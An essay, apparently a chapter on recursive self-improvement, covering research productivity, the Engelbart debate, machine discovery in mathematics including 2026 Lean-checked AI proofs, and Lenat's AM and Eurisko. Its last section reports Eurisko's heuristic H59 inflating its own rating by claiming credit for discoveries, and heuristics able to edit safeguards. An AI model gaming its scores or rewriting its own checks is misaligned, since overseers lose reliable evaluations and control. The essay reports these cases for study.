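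Other jumps had more ordinary causes. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship was a good idea. It lost money for years. Aeroplanes had been gradually improving and getting faster long before 1919, but until then none had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Once they did, the speed record for the crossing jumped.

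Even in this sample of trends, which was chosen for its jumps, large, clear jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of each trend's progress on average. The rest came from other, usually smaller steps. Jumps may still matter more than that figure suggests, because in fourteen of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. Apparently a good insight can open up a new line of research in which ordinary steps bring larger gains. Such a change makes progress faster, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

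### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have tried to measure how much research those ordinary steps require. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of the number of researchers and their productivity. This means that

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that this pace now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by their measure each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much growth as before.

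Engineers have also long used computers to design the chips that go into later, faster computers. Even with this simple form of feedback, keeping growth steady took far more researchers. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, progress would probably have slowed.

The size of that decline is uncertain because it depends on what counts as one idea, as Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Bloom and colleagues assume that a constant flow of ideas about chips produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

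Guzey and colleagues also complain that the definition changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed amount each year. For crops they used percentage growth, although yields also rose in roughly a straight line. When economists choose the unit that makes past progress look steady, any increase in the number of researchers looks like a fall in productivity.

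Percentage growth still seems the more useful measure for studying an intelligence explosion, because it shows how much more effort each successive doubling takes. But transistor counts are only one scale for measuring computers, as Elo ratings are for chess skill, and a computer with twice as many transistors may not be twice as useful for research.

The figure of 18 also depends on which researchers are counted. Bloom and colleagues themselves calculated that it falls to 8 if only semiconductor research is included. Guzey and colleagues could reverse the result, but only by assuming that much of this research was irrelevant to transistor density, that the field had lost talented people to software, and that the companies had become less efficient. They consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed had really stayed constant. The evidence for some decline in the productivity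 of chip research is fairly good, but the exact amount is uncertain.

It is harder to say whether ideas are running out in general. Engineers eventually exhaust the possibilities of one technology, but they may then find a better one, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole United States economy and estimated that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Their estimate relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. This measure clearly misses a lot of innovation. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

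Kang and colleagues used citations instead. They found that the number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, while their index of knowledge had grown in roughly a straight line. They acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and it doesn't account for what the papers say.

### Why didn't better tools cause runaway growth?

People have also improved the tools they think with. John Napier published his logarithms in 1614, which allowed astronomers to replace long multiplications with additions. Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly said that logarithms had doubled the astronomer's life by shortening his work. Good notation can help in a similar way. In Leibniz's notation for calculus, the chain rule is

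dy/dx = (dy/du) × (du/dx).

The two du terms appear to cancel, so a student can remember and use the rule without working through the proof each time.

These tools brought lasting gains, but mostly in one part of the work. Logarithms made calculation much faster without helping an astronomer decide what to calculate. They also did little to help anyone invent another tool as useful. The feedback from better tools to still better ones was therefore weak.

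Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, tried to strengthen that feedback. In his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them in its own work, and so become better at building the next ones. His team at the Stanford Research Institute developed the mouse and a working hypertext system. In 1968 he demonstrated these inventions, along with video conferencing and shared documents, to about a thousand computer professionals in a presentation later called "the Mother of All Demos". But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

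In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what this case shows. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool that would keep improving its own tools until it could dominate most industries, and he thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood decades early what the important tools would look like, yet these tools don't seem to have made his team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much.

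Yudkowsky thought the feedback was too weak because the mouse helped people only slightly and left their brains unchanged. People still had to do most of the work on the next tool. He suggested that the outcome might have been very different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson doubted that the gain was so small, and he also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Farming, writing and computers all gave people new things to improve, which made other improvements possible. Economic history gives this objection some support. The Industrial Revolution, like farming before it, made growth much faster without any comparable change in the brain, so better tools and institutions can raise the rate of growth. But Hanson added that no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools in all of history had produced a large and lasting change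 of this kind.

Engelbart's project ended too early to show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right, and both explanations fit what happened. Hanson's view implies that more users would have helped most, while Yudkowsky's implies that even a large community would have made only modest gains until someone found a way to improve the people themselves. Thousands of companies and universities later developed Engelbart's ideas, and computing improved enormously over several decades, which supports Hanson's view that the community mattered. But that progress depended on human researchers throughout, so it can't show what would happen if researchers improved as quickly as their tools.

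### What changes when researchers can be copied?

Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a laboratory has trained an AI system that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. This removes one of the limits reflected in the economic data, the time needed to produce new researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same economic growth. If AI systems allowed that effort to double every year or two, progress could speed up even as ideas became harder to find, at least until the laboratories ran short of chips.

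The history of multiple discovery suggests that copies of an AI system would often duplicate one another's work. In Price's model, 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, which stand for discoveries, and together they find 632. Twice as many people would find 865, and ten times as many would find nearly all of them, only 58 per cent more than the first group. Copies might do even worse, because they have the same training and would probably tend to pursue the same ideas. A laboratory could reduce the duplication by assigning them different problems and having them share their results. The model also leaves out the new problems that each discovery opens up, so finding one set of ideas sooner would allow work on the next to start sooner.

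Copies could also supply some of the small insights that Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked. Thousands of AI agents could use a new research tool, report its faults and fix them within days. This would work best for tools that only the agents use, because developers improving a product for people would still need to learn how people use it.

No earlier generation of researchers could redesign the minds of the next. Poincaré could describe his sense of which combinations were promising, but he couldn't transfer it to a colleague. If developers trained an AI system to judge ideas better, every copy could have that improvement, and it would help with most kinds of research, whereas logarithms sped up a single step. That would come much closer to Yudkowsky's imaginary mouse. We therefore can't tell from human history how large such improvements would be or how many there are to find.

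## What have machines discovered in mathematics and science?

Computer programs have been making discoveries since the 1950s, but people have always chosen the problems, put them into a form a computer could handle, and decided what would count as an answer. How much credit a program deserves depends on how much work was left for it to do and how people could check its answer.

### Theorems and planets

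Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in elementary logic. They gave it five axioms from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and a few rules for getting from one formula to another. The program worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for guiding a search. It could miss a proof, but trying every possible derivation would have taken far too long.

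The three researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter to prove and let it use each one it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 and found a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Anyone could check these proofs by confirming that each step followed one of the rules, but the theorems had been in print for more than forty years.

BACON, which the computer scientist Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and later developed with Simon and others, looked for scientific laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it proposed a law. These rules were enough to recover Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619. In the table below, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the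 Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years it takes to orbit.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

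A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

In their 1992 paper *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part for BACON by giving it exactly the two columns of numbers it needed. Kepler had no such table and worked from records of where the planets appeared in the sky. He spent years on theories about musical harmony and regular solids. A 1990 experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon unintentionally supports the objection. They gave the two columns to 14 students, and four found the law.

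BACON's heuristics could find a relationship between concepts that people already had, but they had no way of producing the concepts. Given twenty candidate quantities, a computer could try all 190 pairs in moments. But "average distance from the Sun" appears on a list of candidates only if someone already thinks the planets go round the Sun.

### An open problem and a robot

In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of additions don't matter. The third, with n standing for "not", is

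n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, tried and failed to settle the question for sixty years. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved that the equations are enough, after about eight days of computing. McCune had chosen the settings for the search, and another researcher, Steve Winker, had already shown that finding two elements related in a certain way would suffice. EQP completed the proof by deriving equations from other equations. The proof was short enough for mathematicians to check line by line. Unlike the Logic Theorist, EQP had answered an open question.

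In the natural sciences, a person or machine has to do an experiment. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible. Using a model of yeast's chemistry and a database of genes from other organisms, Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled those known to produce these enzymes elsewhere. It then grew strains that lacked each suspected gene and measured whether they grew differently.

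Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers then confirmed by hand that three of the genes produced one of the enzymes. These were modest additions to knowledge. Adam could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day, but people had designed the model and chosen the kinds of hypothesis and experiment in advance.

### Systems that learn how to search

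AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, learned its own search rules, whereas McCune and Langley wrote the rules for their programs. It looked for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method takes eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 49.

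DeepMind's researchers turned the problem into a single-player game. The player starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication and tries to reduce it to zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move subtracts a simple pattern, which corresponds to one multiplication in the method. AlphaTensor learned which moves were promising by playing repeatedly. It found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 equals 0. A computer can check such a method exactly by multiplying everything out.

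Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from another of AlphaTensor's methods, which multiplied 5×5 matrices in 96 steps, and reduced the count to 95. Matrix multiplication is also most of the work a neural network's hardware does. When DeepMind scored methods by their running time on particular chips, AlphaTensor found some that were about 10 to 20 per cent faster than standard ones for large matrices.

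FunSearch (DeepMind, 2023) used a language model in place of a special-purpose player. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which appear in the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards with no set in it, and the largest one in the game has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know the largest possible size for any number of features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

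People gave FunSearch a short program that builds a collection one card at a time and rejects any card that would complete a set. They left blank the function that decides which cards to try first, and the language model wrote versions of it. An automatic evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions without human judgement, ran each version and counted the cards in the resulting collection. FunSearch kept the higher-scoring versions and gave some of them to the language model, which wrote new ones. After many rounds, one version produced a collection of 512 cards.

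A computer can confirm this in a fraction of a second. For any two cards, exactly one third card completes a set, so the computer only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third card is not in the collection. Most of the language model's suggestions were useless, but the evaluator discarded them. The output was a short program rather than a list of cards, so the researchers could read it. On related problems, reading the programs helped them notice symmetries that they used to search further.

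A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by practising on about 80 million mathematical statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). In 2024 it solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and DeepMind's separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. AlphaProof's three included one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

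### Disputes over credit

Progress sped up greatly in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces the change to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart.

In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the official wording of the problem allows such a force. On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on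 breakdowns in related fluid equations. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began.

OpenAI had fully written its results in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results he released and held back a fourth because the checking hadn't finished. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, in the quarrel over conduct that followed, Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer, and that Bubeck called this "false and inflammatory". In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. Understanding AI treats the problem as solved, but the institute had not awarded the prize.

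Also in September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes. According to The New York Times, a Copenhagen research group replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people supplied much more than the question. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as described, but not who contributed which ideas.

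In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a result. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web, so their results are unconfirmed until someone checks them.

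One of the manuscripts proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the famous unsolved Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof combined ideas people had already considered but hadn't put together. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page.

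### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number. The sum works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to almost every other value. Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be.

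On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. He had worked on it for about six weeks, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Hindustan Times summarises his account, in which he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's main tool came from calculus and fails when applied to whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude determined how long the chain had to be. MeteoWeb cites accounts that credit Claude with the idea of the chain. In either case, Alpöge, a specialist, chose the approach, and he admits that Claude then went beyond the mathematics he had mastered.

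The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in it depends on Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step against a few logical axioms. Even so, the proof might establish something subtly different from the real hypothesis, it might contain a gap, or the kernel might have a bug.

Loeffler and Stoll had dealt with much of the first risk a year earlier. Their paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis that they helped to write for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Gaps are possible because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, as the lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recompiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems relied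 only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A leftover "sorry" would have appeared as an additional axiom.

To guard against bugs, volunteers ran the proof through several proof checkers (kernels) written by different programmers, since two independent programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

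The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved the next day. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verification covers the original hypothesis and an extension to Dirichlet L-functions. A further extension by the company Axiom Math relies on three outside results that nobody has yet checked against the published theorems. Mathematicians are also still reading a 900-page proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI.

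Mathematicians can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Alpöge had a machine-written explanation, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't release it. Radziwiłł complained that the release doesn't answer "why?" at all, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

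On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, published a version of the proof that runs to 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes how Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. These requirements conflict. For example, the only whole number that is divisible by a million and smaller than a million is zero.

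On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that she wrote with help from ChatGPT. She defines a weighted sum over prime numbers, samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the sum stays below a particular limit. A single zero of the zeta function that violated the hypothesis would make the sum exceed that limit. But Holtz doesn't prove that the sum stays below the limit, which is the hardest part. For that, readers still have to rely on the Lean proof.

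It is therefore still unclear whether Claude found a new principle or an extremely long combination of old ones. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Keating thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough. The answer matters more for recursive self-improvement than the theorem does, because a system that finds new concepts could do something BACON couldn't.

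### Why cheap checking helps

Nearly all the clear successes come from problems where a computer can check an answer quickly and reliably. A system can then be wrong most of the time and still find a good answer. Suppose only one candidate in a million is good. If a check takes a hundredth of a second, one computer can test a million candidates in less than three hours. If each check takes a day in a laboratory, the same search takes about 2,700 years. Lee Kyu-hwan, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that answers from AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, are easy to verify because they are programs, and that even if eight out of ten are wrong, the other two may lead to new research.

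Quick automatic checks also help train AI systems. AlphaProof could practise on millions of statements because Lean could check its proofs without a human teacher. Automatic checks also let people rely on work they can't follow. Anthropic reports that in 2026 Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This was a translation of known mathematics rather than a discovery, but it ran to about fourteen million lines, and people would have had little reason to trust it without an automatic checker.

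But a problem can be hard even when its solutions are easy to check. Mathematicians could have checked a proof of the Robbins conjecture at any time after 1933, but for decades nobody found one. FunSearch could improve its collections gradually because 500 cards is measurably better than 496, while half a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such score. Lean could confirm individual steps, but someone had to judge whether those steps helped to reach a proof. Checkers had existed for decades before 2026, so most of the recent change must come from systems that propose better candidates.

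The pattern may also be partly an illusion. People agree that the machine succeeded at cap sets because anyone can count the cards. If an AI system suggested a fruitful way of thinking about cells, biologists might take ten years to recognize its value, and by then they might not agree on where it came from.

### How far is AI research like mathematics?

Some AI research closely resembles the cap-set problem. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blog thezvi reviews, the model writes a small program that performs a calculation on a chip. An evaluator can confirm that the output is unchanged and measure how much faster the program runs. In another, the model tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. Tests like these give a numerical score, which can be available within minutes when the trained model is small enough.

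For many other changes, a small trial provides evidence but not proof, because the gain may vanish in a large model. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, ten of which would help at full scale. If small trials pass nine of those ten, but also 10 per cent of the useless ideas, the laboratory is left with 108 candidates and has to pay for larger trials to find the nine good ones.

AI research also lacks an equivalent of the formal statement in Mathlib. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but "a more capable model" has no exact definition, so researchers use benchmarks. A change can raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful, or improve its programming while making it worse at something nobody measured. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, has estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. 80,000 Hours warns that the estimate comes from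 tasks that are easy to grade, and that messier work may not have sped up as much.

Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation needed to improve AI models, so the result might foreshadow faster progress in AI, though it adds that nobody knows. The resemblance seems strongest for work such as faster matrix multiplication, where researchers can check an answer exactly. It is much weaker for choosing training data, where training the model may be the only conclusive test.

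Better small trials would make more of AI research resemble mathematics. In the example, a trial that passed only 1 per cent of the useless ideas would leave about 19 candidates instead of 108, with the same ideas and chips. AI systems might help to design such trials. But researchers have to check a small trial's predictions against the results of large training runs, and even the richest laboratories can afford only a few of those.

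## What did AM and Eurisko show about programs that improve their own methods?

A system that designed better small trials would improve the methods of AI research as well as use them. In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began trying to build a program that could improve its own methods. He had just finished AM, which explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change its heuristics. Both attracted a lot of attention, and people still disagree about how much of the work the programs did themselves.

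### How AM worked

AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as sets, equality and union. *AM* (1976), Lenat's doctoral thesis, describes each concept as a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most slots were empty at first, and AM tried to fill them. Filling them often created new concepts with empty slots of their own.

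AM soon had far more slots than it could fill, so it kept an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by how interesting they were likely to be. A typical task was to find examples of prime numbers. Each task came with one or more reasons for doing it, which AM used to calculate the task's priority. With no particular theorem to find, AM carried out the top task, spending longer on it if the reasons were good, and then moved on to the next.

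AM's tasks came from about 250 heuristics. For instance, if AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic created a task to generalise it, since a slightly less restrictive version might be more interesting. AM could do only the tasks its heuristics created, so removing a heuristic left it with less to explore. In a chess program, by contrast, the rules determine the possible moves and heuristics rule out the bad ones, so a program with fewer heuristics has more moves to consider.

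### From sets to prime numbers

AM's route to prime numbers began when it searched for examples of equal sets and found very few. The heuristic about rare examples led it to generalise equality into a looser relation that holds between any two collections of the same size.

A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard way to represent collections of each size. Ken Haase of MIT, who later tried to rebuild Lenat's programs, explains this step in *Discovery Systems* (1987). CANONIZE searched for a transformation f such that

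x and y are the same size if and only if f(x) = f(y).

The transformation AM found replaces every element with the symbol T, so three apples and three chairs both become (T T T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers".

AM reached multiplication in several ways. One was to take two collections, replace every element of the first with a complete copy of the second, and merge the copies. For (T T T) and (T T), the result has six Ts. AM also reached multiplication through repeated addition, and it rated multiplication highly because the different definitions agreed. Another heuristic was to examine the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to factors and divisors.

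AM then looked for extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, and only the number 1 had one divisor. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were squares of numbers with exactly two divisors. For example, 49 is the square of 7, and its divisors are 1, 7 and 49. AM estimated the chance that this was a coincidence at less than one in a thousand, and raised the rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user told AM to call these numbers primes.

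About a dozen tasks later, AM conjectured the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every number greater than 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of well-known concepts and theorems in one hour. It couldn't prove any of the theorems, and Lenat says it discovered no new mathematics purely on its own.

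### Why AM stalled

AM's results got worse as it moved further from sets. Lenat thought this was because heuristics are often just hindsight. Someone who has worked with primes for years knows which questions about them tend to be worth asking, but AM had only just discovered primes. It still had its original heuristics and had difficulty forming new ones that suited its new concepts. For example, it defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and stopped exploring it. It never mastered remainders, or even the idea of one number being greater than another, and its progress in number theory stopped.

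CANONIZE had the same problem. It recognised only a few kinds of difference between lists, such as a change in the elements or their order. The numbers it had helped to create were lists of identical Ts, which differ in almost none of these ways, so CANONIZE could do nothing with them and AM used it only once. Haase suggests that a more general version might have grouped numbers by their remainders.

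### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. In Eurisko, each heuristic was a concept with slots, like a set or a number, so other heuristics could examine and alter it. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that the first results were terrible. Each heuristic had one slot for its condition and one for its action. Some of these slots held more than a page of Lisp code, and a blind change to that much code almost always breaks it.

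Over six years, Lenat and eventually Eurisko itself divided these two slots into dozens of smaller ones. For instance, one held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, and another a slower test to confirm that it was. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and changing such small pieces often produced a heuristic that worked.

One of Eurisko's heuristics proposed generalising any operator that had succeeded many times. Heuristics counted as operators, so when a heuristic called H12 had done well, Eurisko added the task of generalising it. Another heuristic then replaced the AND between the conditions in H12's quick test with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, because only one of the conditions had to be true. But the slower test rejected all the additional cases, so the change achieved nothing.

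Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the condition of any heuristic. Another prohibited generalising the quick test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Because most of these were probably too strict, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually made the first heuristic and a variant of the second permanent.

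This was a real but modest improvement in Eurisko's methods. But Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. In mathematics, Eurisko began with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in 500 hours. About 200 of these proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. One of the new heuristics was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse, even if the program would use it only once. Multiplying, for example, is quick, but its inverse, finding factors, is slow by a crude method. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

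### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to build a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which allows around 10⁵⁰ designs. The battles were tactically simple, so the better fleet usually won.

Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had used a computer to work out that this kind of fleet was best. Eurisko changed the fleet at random and simulated a battle between the old version and the new one. It then compared the two and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner, such as using more ships or heavier armour. These rules guided later changes. A more general rule was to choose a nearly extreme design rather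 than the most extreme one.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 large ships destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five of their own. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found the value of such ships by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet.

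Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Most of its specific rules no longer applied, but Lenat says the general ones still did, and the rule about nearly extreme designs quickly produced a ship that decided the final. The two victories are weaker evidence than they may seem, because almost all the other entrants in 1981 had brought much the same fleet, so a design that could beat one could beat nearly all.

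Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the rules. One rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people and did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because the program had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

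Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko about 40 per cent. The program ran for 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and each morning Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He said Eurisko had produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, but that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

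### Chip design

Eurisko also worked on chips with several layers of components. It combined pieces of metal and treated silicon, calculated how each combination would behave, and kept the useful ones. At first it rediscovered standard parts such as the transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineering professor, thought Eurisko was working at too low a level, so Lenat's group had it arrange paths for electric current instead. They planned for Gibbons to work out how to make any promising design.

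Heuristics that favoured symmetry soon led to a small device that calculates two logical functions at once, OR (true if at least one input is true) and NAND (true unless both are). Lenat reports that about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and that this work took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. Checking a design again took little effort, because Eurisko could calculate what it would do without anyone building it.

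### The rule that claimed credit

Eurisko rated each heuristic on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One of the first it created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could edit any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. The group finally had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had created, and it was one of the first to be eliminated.

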